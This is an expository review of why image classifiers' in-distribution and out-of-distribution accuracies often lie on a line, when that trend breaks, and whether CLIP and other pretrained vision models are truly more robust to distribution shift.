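The difficulty account implies that models mostly struggle with the same images. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, tested a version of this by measuring how often a weaker model is right where a stronger one is wrong. If a 60 percent model and an 80 percent model made mistakes independently, this would happen on 12 percent of images. Among 66 ImageNet models, every pair had a rate below 9 percent, and about three quarters of the pairs had a rate below 5 percent.

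Suppose each model correctly classified every image that weaker models do, plus an extra group of images. If a shift changed each extra group's share of the test set by the same factor, every point of accuracy gained on the old test set would add a fixed amount on the new one, and the models would lie exactly on a line. Mania and Sra prove that the models stay near a line if the factors differ only moderately.

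Both conditions are necessary for this guarantee. In one of Mania and Sra's examples, three models with accuracies of 60, 70 and 80 percent are perfectly ordered, but a large shift changes their scores to 50, 90 and 90. This puts the middle model 20 points off the line through the other two. In another example, the models make independent mistakes, and the middle one is 16 points off after a shift no larger, by their measure, than the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2. Perfect ordering would have kept it within 5.5 points. Their result reduces the question of why the line appears to why models make such similar mistakes, which it does not explain.

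### The Gaussian theorem

Miller and colleagues derived a line without assuming anything about difficulty. Their setting has two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and an image is a list x of d numbers. The average image is m for one class and −m for the other, and each number varies independently around its average with variance σ². A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers, with weights θ, and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. Its ID probit accuracy is θ·m / (σ‖θ‖), where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector.

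The shift changes the class average and the noise:

m′ = αm + βΔ

σ′ = γσ

Here α strengthens or weakens the original difference between the classes, γ changes the noise, and β moves the class averages in a random direction Δ of length 1. Substituting these into the formula for accuracy gives

probit(OOD) = (α/γ) × probit(ID) + (β/γσ) × cos(θ, Δ)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second is a model's deviation from it, which depends on the angle between its weights and the shift. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, and the cosine is typically about 1/√d. The theorem makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the deviation is at most

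(β/γσ) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

If β/(γσ) is 0.5, the 95 percent confidence bound on the probit scale is 0.14 for 100 dimensions and 0.004 for 100,000. In a simulation with 100,000 dimensions, linear classifiers followed the predicted line, and so did nearest-neighbour classifiers, which the theorem does not cover.

The result depends on the shift direction Δ being independent of the model weights θ. The training data can shape the weights in any way, as long as the weights carry no information about Δ. Models can then differ greatly and still share a line. An adversary who chose the shift after inspecting the models would violate this condition, and pretraining data that contain information about the shift might too.

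The theorem's setting is much simpler than real photographs. Its line also has no offset, so a model that guesses at random before the shift still guesses at random afterwards. The lines in the surveys generally need an offset, which the theorem does not explain.

### Two exceptions: image noise and tissue slides

The theorem also assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction. In real images, neighbouring pixels tend to vary together, a pattern that a covariance matrix Σ describes. Suppose someone adds independent noise with variance κ² to every pixel. A linear classifier's accuracy then changes as follows:

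probit(OOD) = probit(ID) × √(θᵀΣθ / (θᵀΣθ + κ²‖θ‖²))

The factor under the root differs between classifiers, so two classifiers with the same ID accuracy can have different OOD accuracies. If the added noise has the same covariance pattern as the images, the factor is the same for every classifier and the accuracies fall on a line again.

Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10. The R² of the line was 0.44 with independent noise on each pixel and 0.93 with noise of similar strength that matched the covariance of CIFAR-10 images. This is good evidence that covariance matters, because the fit improved when they changed the shift as the theory suggested. But they could not say in general which shifts will produce a line. They also found that every corruption gave a straighter trend on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and did not explain why.

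Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tissue slides, is a more serious exception because its shift is natural. Models predict whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour. The OOD images come from a hospital that supplied no training images, and hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models with 95 percent ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent.

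Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, so random variation between runs does not fully explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation, and strong data augmentation reduced the spread without eliminating it. Miller and colleagues suspected that the spread arises because the images are too alike, since many come from the same slide or hospital. They imitated this similarity on CIFAR-10 by building test sets from altered copies of a few images, and OOD accuracy became more variable. This result makes their explanation plausible but doesn't establish it for the tissue slides.

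### When better ID accuracy means worse OOD accuracy

The trend can slope downward when models use a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the label in the training images but is not part of what the label means. For example, in a task of telling waterbirds from landbirds, the background might match the bird in 95 percent of ID images but only 5 percent of OOD images. Each hypothetical model below judges some images by background alone and the rest by the bird.

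| Model | Images judged by background | Accuracy when judging by the bird | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 20% | 80% | 83% | 65% |
| C | 40% | 80% | 86% | 50% |
| D | 40% | 90% | 92% | 56% |

From A to C, growing reliance on the background raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy. From C to D, better recognition of birds raises both. The overall trend therefore depends on which of these differences is larger among the models compared.

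Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found downward trends on Camelyon17. They produced 1,000 classifiers by retraining only the last layer of ten networks of the same design, each with ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all of the networks, longer retraining raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. To cover a wider range, they also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features. Among these, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

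Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because they sampled too few kinds of model. When they pooled the ten groups and kept only the classifiers with ten passes, the downward trend disappeared and a vertical band remained. They also found inverse correlations on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds, an artificial dataset whose makers deliberately reversed the backgrounds, and a collection of paper abstracts.

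The model with the best ID accuracy can therefore be the wrong choice. Miller and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 networks after every training pass and found them on the line each time, so the earlier result doesn't show that the surveys' lines generally come from poor sampling. The ordinary classifiers on Camelyon17 also covered a narrow range of ID accuracy, and the trend was hard to see in some groups.

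Wrong training labels can also produce a downward trend. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour partly predicts the label, in this case whether the digit is below five. Small networks were trained on partly corrupted labels until they reproduced every label, including the wrong ones. OOD accuracy, measured on new, correctly labelled digits with a weaker link between colour and label, correlated positively with ID accuracy when label noise was low and negatively when it was high.

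They repeated the test on satellite images from fMoW, adding an artificial link between region and label, and trained more than 400 models. With a label noise rate of 0.5, models that had memorised all the training labels showed an inverse correlation. The correlation was positive without label noise, and positive but weaker for models that trained on noisy labels without fully memorising them.

Sanyal and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. To reproduce a wrong label, a model must use features unrelated to the class, and a shift in those features then causes errors. More data may not help, because a larger dataset with the same noise rate contains more wrong labels to memorise. In their linear simulations with label noise, adding data raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. However, a noise rate of 0.5 is extreme. ImageNet also contains some wrong labels, and models trained on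 it still follow a tight line on ImageNetV2.

### Can a benchmark with a line test for spurious cues?

Researchers who want models to ignore spurious cues often compare methods on WILDS and on DomainBed, another collection of shifted datasets. Ordinary training often does as well on these benchmarks as methods designed to ignore such cues. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute this to flaws in the benchmarks.

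Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the line should disappear when a spurious cue becomes misleading in the test images, because using the cue raises a model's ID accuracy but lowers its OOD accuracy. Most of the popular datasets they examined do show a line. They infer that these datasets lack harmful changes in spurious cues, so a model can use every correlation in the training data and still score well. They call such benchmarks misspecified and derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a similar condition, that the non-causal correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new data.

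Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of these show a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube could score well on such images but miss patients who have not yet been treated.

A line can also appear when every model relies on a harmful cue to the same degree. Models C and D in the table both lose 36 points when the backgrounds reverse, but they lie on a rising line. Model B, which uses the background less, has an effective robustness of 18 points relative to that line. A benchmark made of these images would therefore detect an improvement even though ordinary models fall on a line. Sanyal and colleagues' results on satellite images support this, because the correlation stayed positive after they planted a spurious cue, as long as the labels were correct.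 The change in that cue may have been too weak to meet Salaudeen and colleagues' conditions, but the example of C and D does not depend on a weak change.

The argument is still a good reason not to treat a line as proof that spurious cues are harmless. It is a weaker objection to test sets like ImageNetV2, which are meant to measure accuracy on new photographs, whatever the cause of the errors.

Salaudeen's later work with another team complicates the claim that the benchmarks lack harmful shifts. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* describes a search for subsets of OOD images on which ID and OOD accuracy are most negatively correlated. In a set of 71,433 chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. For wildlife photographs from one camera location, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on about 16 percent of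 the images. In PACS, which tests object recognition on sketches, only about 6 percent of the images formed such a subset.

Because such a search could find patterns that exist only by chance, the team chose the images with one group of models and tested the correlation on others. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and the images that models most often got wrong showed a correlation near zero, so the selected images are not simply the hardest. But the team tested the new models on the same images, so it remains uncertain how well the subsets describe future data. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That is possible, but a negative correlation alone shows only that models with better average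 performance tend to do worse on those images.

### Checking for the line without labels

Someone who deploys a classifier often has plenty of new images but no labels, so they can't plot OOD accuracy. In 2022, Baek and colleagues proposed using agreement, the share of images on which two models give the same answer, because it can be measured without labels. They found that when neural networks' accuracies follow a line, the agreement between pairs of networks usually follows a line with nearly the same slope and offset.

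The method measures how often each pair of models agrees on ID images and on OOD images. It fits a line to these agreement rates on the probit scale, then uses the line to convert each model's known ID accuracy into a predicted OOD accuracy. If the agreement points do not form a line, the user has reason to distrust the prediction.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with nine other label-free predictors on 29 OOD datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It scored each method by the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance, where 1 means the method ranked the models perfectly. The table includes two of the alternatives, ATC and COT. ATC counts the images on which a model's confidence exceeds a threshold learned from ID data. COT compares the mix of classes a model predicts on new images with the true mix in ID data.

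| Test set | Agreement | ATC | COT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.357 |
| ObjectNet | 0.973 | 0.794 | 0.706 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 0.859 | 0.964 | 0.681 |
| iWildCam (wildlife photos) | 0.508 | 0.669 | 0.190 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | −0.637 | 0.296 | 0.796 |
| CheXpert (X-rays of ill women) | −0.530 | 0.052 | −0.786 |

Agreement exceeded 0.7, the threshold Yu and colleagues set for an effective method, on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other predictor. But it worked best where ID accuracy already ranks the models well, as on ImageNetV2. On Camelyon17, it tended to rank worse models higher. COT did well on Camelyon17 but failed badly on CheXpert, and none of the ten methods was effective on iWildCam. Yu and colleagues suggest that many of the failures come from spurious correlations, which can make models confidently wrong.

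These scores measure how well a method ranks models, not how close its predicted accuracies are to the actual ones. They also don't test whether a poor fit among the agreement points would have warned a user about Camelyon17, so agreement may be more useful as a warning than its Camelyon17 score suggests.

Results from a different labelled OOD test set may not help much in predicting a model's accuracy on new images. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi et al., 2025) found that in language models, after controlling for ID performance, doing well on one OOD test set did not consistently predict doing well on another. Labelling some of the new images is a more direct check. A random sample of 400 is enough to estimate one model's accuracy to within about five percentage points, whether or not the linear trend holds.

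## Whether CLIP and other large pretrained models are more robust

Most models in the early surveys were trained on images from the same source as their ID test set. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP, a method for training models on images and the text that accompanies them on the web, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They reported that OpenAI's CLIP models lost far less accuracy on new kinds of pictures than ImageNet models did. Later researchers have mostly confirmed the measurements but disagree about what explains them.

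### What CLIP does and what OpenAI found

CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that turns a text into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million image-text pairs, in batches of 32,768. Training made each image's list more similar to its own text's list and less similar to the lists for the other texts in the batch.

The trained model can then sort pictures into any list of classes. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a goldfish", and the model picks the class whose sentence best matches the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has not trained on the target dataset. The best CLIP model scored 76.2 percent on ImageNet, the same as the original ResNet-50, which had trained on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures.

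Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on seven shifted datasets, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. According to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains 50,000 black-and-white sketches of all 1,000 classes. Researchers usually count both as natural shifts, but drawings differ from ImageNet much more than another set of photographs does.

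An ordinary ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on the seven shifted datasets as on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on those datasets by up to 75 percent.

The team then used the ImageNet training set to fit a linear classifier to the best CLIP model's image features. ImageNet accuracy rose 9.2 points to 85.4 percent, but average accuracy on the shifted datasets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2 but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. Nearly all of CLIP's effective robustness (its accuracy on shifted data beyond what the line predicts from ImageNet accuracy) disappeared, mainly because ImageNet accuracy had risen without a matching gain on the shifted datasets. Radford and colleagues cautioned that this did not prove that ImageNet training causes the usual gap between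 ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on shifted data, because CLIP also differed from earlier models in its training data and its use of text.

### Other pretrained models, and fine-tuning

Miller and colleagues found mixed results for pretrained models the same year. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on the target dataset. On re-creations of CIFAR-10 and on satellite images, accuracy rose but the models stayed on the line. On wildlife photos, the fine-tuned models followed a different trend from models trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues suggested that ImageNet's more varied camera angles might help with unfamiliar wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

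ImageNet models can also classify CIFAR-10 pictures without fine-tuning if their answers are restricted to the ten relevant classes. Models tested this way lay well above the CIFAR-10 line, while two CLIP models lay only slightly above it. A model can therefore gain effective robustness on this test without learning from text. These results fit the Gaussian theorem, which assumes that a model's weights are independent of the shift, because pretraining on other images can break that assumption.

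Fine-tuning tends to reduce the advantage. Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness falls almost steadily as fine-tuning proceeds. WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models, recovers part of the lost robustness. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that CLIP models had an average effective robustness of −1.3 points after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, compared with 8.3 for WiSE-FT. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) added a penalty for complexity during fine-tuning, which raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet and on all five shifted datasets tested.

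### Text or training images?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, their source, text in training, text prompts in testing, and the contrastive objective, which rewards the model for matching the right pairs. The researchers ruled out the number of images using the earlier finding that adding images from the same source moves models along the line.

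To isolate the effect of text, Fang and colleagues needed images with both class labels and original captions. ImageNet's standard release has only labels, but many of its images came from Flickr, and an older release listed their web addresses. The researchers used these addresses to retrieve the titles, descriptions and tags that Flickr users had written. After matching the images to the standard training set and removing profanity, they had 463,622 images with both labels and text, which they called ImageNet-Captions. One image labelled "payphone", for example, is titled "A Phone Call at Night". The text contains the class name for 94 percent of the images.

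They trained CLIP models on the images and captions, and trained ordinary classifiers with the same image network on the images and labels. Both groups followed roughly the same line on the shifted datasets, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's models. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

A second experiment instead removed the language model. It used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images. CLIP models trained on this set do have effective robustness. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11 percent of images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class, using that class as the label. This network scored 35.7 percent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 percent on the shifted datasets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9 and 19.9 percent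 and had similar effective robustness.

Prompts and contrastive training also failed to explain CLIP's robustness. In more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, effective robustness rose no more than it does when random guesses are mixed into a model's predictions, which lowers accuracy. Contrastive methods trained only on ImageNet images had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the source of the training images matters most, and that text helps indirectly by letting developers use varied web images without labelling them by hand.

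The captions experiment is strong evidence against a direct effect of text, at least at that scale. But its best model trained on the original captions reached only 31.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet, so the experiment could have missed an effect that appears only in much more accurate models. The experiments also don't identify which property of the images matters. Fang and colleagues call the better training data "more diverse", but YFCC and much of ImageNet come from the same website, so the important difference may be how people selected the pictures.

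Adding a weaker data source to a stronger one can reduce a CLIP model's effective robustness. Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, found that a CLIP model trained on a mixture of two sources had an effective robustness between those of models trained on each source alone.

### Changing the ID test set reverses the result

Shi and colleagues objected that ImageNet is not an in-distribution test set for a model that never trained on it. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the out-of-distribution test. When they plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models, but they mostly lay below them when the comparison used accuracy on held-out YFCC images in place of ImageNet accuracy.

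Suppose two models, one trained on ImageNet and the other on YFCC, both score 38 percent on ImageNetV2. The ImageNet model scores 50 percent on ImageNet and 30 percent on YFCC, while the YFCC model scores 40 and 45 percent. The YFCC model looks more robust if ImageNet is the ID test, because it reaches the same OOD accuracy from a lower ID accuracy, but the ImageNet model looks more robust if YFCC is the ID test.

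Shi and colleagues therefore predicted OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies at once, which replaces the line with a plane:

logit(OOD accuracy) = w₁ × logit(ID accuracy 1) + w₂ × logit(ID accuracy 2) + b

The weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b are fitted to many models, and a model's effective robustness is then its height above the plane. The largest changes appeared when ImageNet models were compared with models trained on 15 million image-text pairs from LAION, a public web collection. The fit used 107 models, including some trained on mixtures of ImageNet and LAION data.

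| OOD test set | R² with ImageNet only | R² with both ID sets | LAION models' effective robustness, ImageNet only (points) | With both ID sets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | +1.42 | −0.03 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | +4.24 | +1.77 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | +9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | +8.71 | −1.10 |
| Average | | | +5.96 | 0.00 |

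The LAION models were used to fit the plane, which partly explains why they lie close to it. Models left out of the fit provide a better test. For larger LAION models from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3 when measured against the plane. They still had 7.5 points on ImageNet-R, so the plane does not explain all of their robustness.

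CLIP is still more accurate on drawings than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy, so someone who needs to classify sketches has good reason to prefer it. But this result undercuts the claim that CLIP generalises further beyond its own training data than other models do. LAION contains many drawings, so accuracy on held-out LAION images probably reflects some skill with drawings, which would explain why it predicts accuracy on ImageNet-R so well. Shi and colleagues agree with Fang and colleagues that training data cause the difference, but they don't count it as robustness.

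They note that their method requires knowing what every model was trained on, so it can't be applied directly to models with private training data, such as OpenAI's original CLIP. It also assumes that the two ID sources resemble each other more than either resembles the OOD images, and that models trained on each source already fall on a line. They were unsure what the training distribution is for WiSE-FT, which edits a model's weights after training.

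### Whether the test pictures are new to CLIP

Web collections are so large that they may contain copies of pictures in the out-of-distribution test sets, or pictures much like them. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1 percent of ImageNet-Sketch images have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04 percent in ImageNet's training set.

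To measure the effect, they started with 200 million LAION images, after removing duplicates, and added the ImageNet training set. For each test picture, they used a CLIP model to find the most similar ImageNet training picture, then removed every LAION image that was more similar to the test picture than that one. The remaining images were no closer to the test set than ImageNet is. They trained a new CLIP model on each reduced collection.

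Removing 8.3 million training images similar to ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2 to 44.8 percent. Removing 5.7 million similar to ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 72.9 to 69.5 percent. Most of the accuracy remained in both cases. The model trained without the sketch-like images still scored well above the usual linear trend, on which a model trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy would score only about 14 percent on ImageNet-Sketch.

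This experiment removed close matches but not whole styles. If the test set contained a sketch of a dog, the training data could still include thousands of sketches of cats and cars. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) describes a later attempt to remove drawings altogether. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, mainly by whether the picture kept fine, realistic texture. They used most of these labels to train classifiers that sorted the unlabelled images. Keeping only the images classified with confidence gave them 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also removed pictures of the wrong kind from the test sets.

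They then trained CLIP models on different sets of 57 million images and averaged accuracy over five cleaned test sets of photographs and seven of renditions.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing some training photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and hardly changed it on photographs. This comparison is cleaner than the one with the random sample, which also contains many ambiguous images. The model trained only on photographs had about as much effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but much less on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

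The two studies are consistent because at least 6.4 percent of the images in the most heavily reduced 2023 collection were still renditions. CLIP apparently needs plenty of drawings in its training data, but they don't have to be near-copies of the test sketches. Perhaps it combines what it learns about dogs from photographs with what it learns about sketches from other objects, but neither study tested this. The 2024 study found that models with more photographs in their training data needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on drawings, so some of what models learn from photographs does help with drawings.

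CLIP's smaller advantage on new photographs needs another explanation. The 2023 study removed about 270,000 training images similar to those in ImageNetV2, and about as many for ObjectNet, and accuracy on each test set changed by less than half a point. But LAION was no more similar to these test sets than ImageNet was, so there was little for the method to remove. None of these studies removed a whole kind of photograph, such as objects seen from odd angles, the way the 2024 study removed drawings.

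In the 2023 data, adding ImageNet to the training data slightly reduced CLIP's advantage on ImageNetV2. Before the team added the ImageNet training set, its CLIP model scored 62.1 percent on ImageNet and 54.2 percent on ImageNetV2, which put its ImageNetV2 score about 5 points above Recht and colleagues' line. Afterward, the model scored 68.7 and 59.7 percent, about 4 points above the line. Its ObjectNet accuracy fell slightly, from 44.8 to 44.0 percent.

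### Newer models, from 2025 and 2026

Developers still test models on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, but the scores are not always comparable. *DINOv3* (2025) reports results on both for a model that learns from images without captions, after training a linear layer on ImageNet. These scores can't be compared directly with zero-shot scores, because in the 2021 tests the same training raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNetV2 and lowered it on ObjectNet. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports state-of-the-art zero-shot accuracy on many benchmarks for a model that handles images and video. It notes that the usual ObjectNet test covers only some of the dataset's 313 classes, and adds a version with all of them.

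Other tests give a mixed picture of CLIP-style models. In *CNS-Bench*, a large CLIP model lost an average of 1 point of accuracy as the image changes grew stronger, while a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet lost 4. But the convolutional network started at 93 percent and CLIP at 87, so CLIP was more accurate only at the strongest level, by 82 to 80. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested many CLIP variants on a benchmark that changes backgrounds, rotation and scale, among other things, and the best averaged 56.8 percent. Larger models were more accurate, but when scale changed, even some of the largest had background-driven error rates of 30 percent or more.

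Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, audited 22 vision-language models. SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP, was the most robust overall. CLIP models fine-tuned to resist adversarial attacks scored 34.2 percent on ImageNet-A, lower than ordinary CLIP. Only the ImageNet-A part of the audit used unaltered photographs. The other parts used computer-generated animals or pictures with misleading text added, so the overall ranking is weaker evidence about natural shift than the phrase "natural semantic variation" in the audit's subtitle suggests.

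*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested how well models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families answer questions about altered pictures. Accuracy on one multiple-choice test fell by as much as 34 points. A mild blur that imitates frosted glass lowered accuracy by 8 points on average, while strong darkening lowered it by less than 2. But these shifts are synthetic, and in the 2020 survey robustness to synthetic shifts was a poor predictor of robustness on new photographs.

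The most recent results for frontier models come from visual puzzles, such as counting points, completing jigsaws and folding shapes. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports accuracy on ID and OOD versions of 24 such tasks.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 80.6% | 12.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.6% | 73.0% | 14.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.3% | 48.7% | 22.6 |

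The models keep the same order on both versions, and the more accurate ones lose less accuracy, as in the ImageNet surveys. Three models are too few to establish a line, and solving these puzzles is a different task from recognising objects in photographs. The benchmark also defines "ID" by its own division of the puzzles, not by what these companies' models were trained on.

### From controlled training to frontier models

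Experimenters can identify causes through controlled training because they choose every image. Fang and colleagues swapped labels for captions, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues swapped photographs for drawings, while keeping most other things fixed. The models were small by current standards, with training sets of half a million to 200 million images and ImageNet accuracies below 70 percent.

Some evidence suggests that the findings hold at larger scales. In the 2024 study, models trained only on photographs reached about the same fraction of ordinary CLIP's accuracy on renditions whether they trained on 4 million or 57 million images. That fraction was around 40 percent for most test sets. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the pattern to continue. But frontier models have usually seen far more images and gone through several more stages of training, and no one has repeated these experiments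 on one.

Outsiders also lack the information about frontier models that the smaller studies relied on, so they can't construct a matching ID test set, fit Shi and colleagues' plane, or check whether the test images appeared in training. ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet have been public since 2019, so a high score on them could reflect better recognition of unfamiliar photographs, training on similar pictures, or exposure to the test images. Testing on photographs taken after a model's training ended would rule out exposure to the test images, but not training on similar ones.
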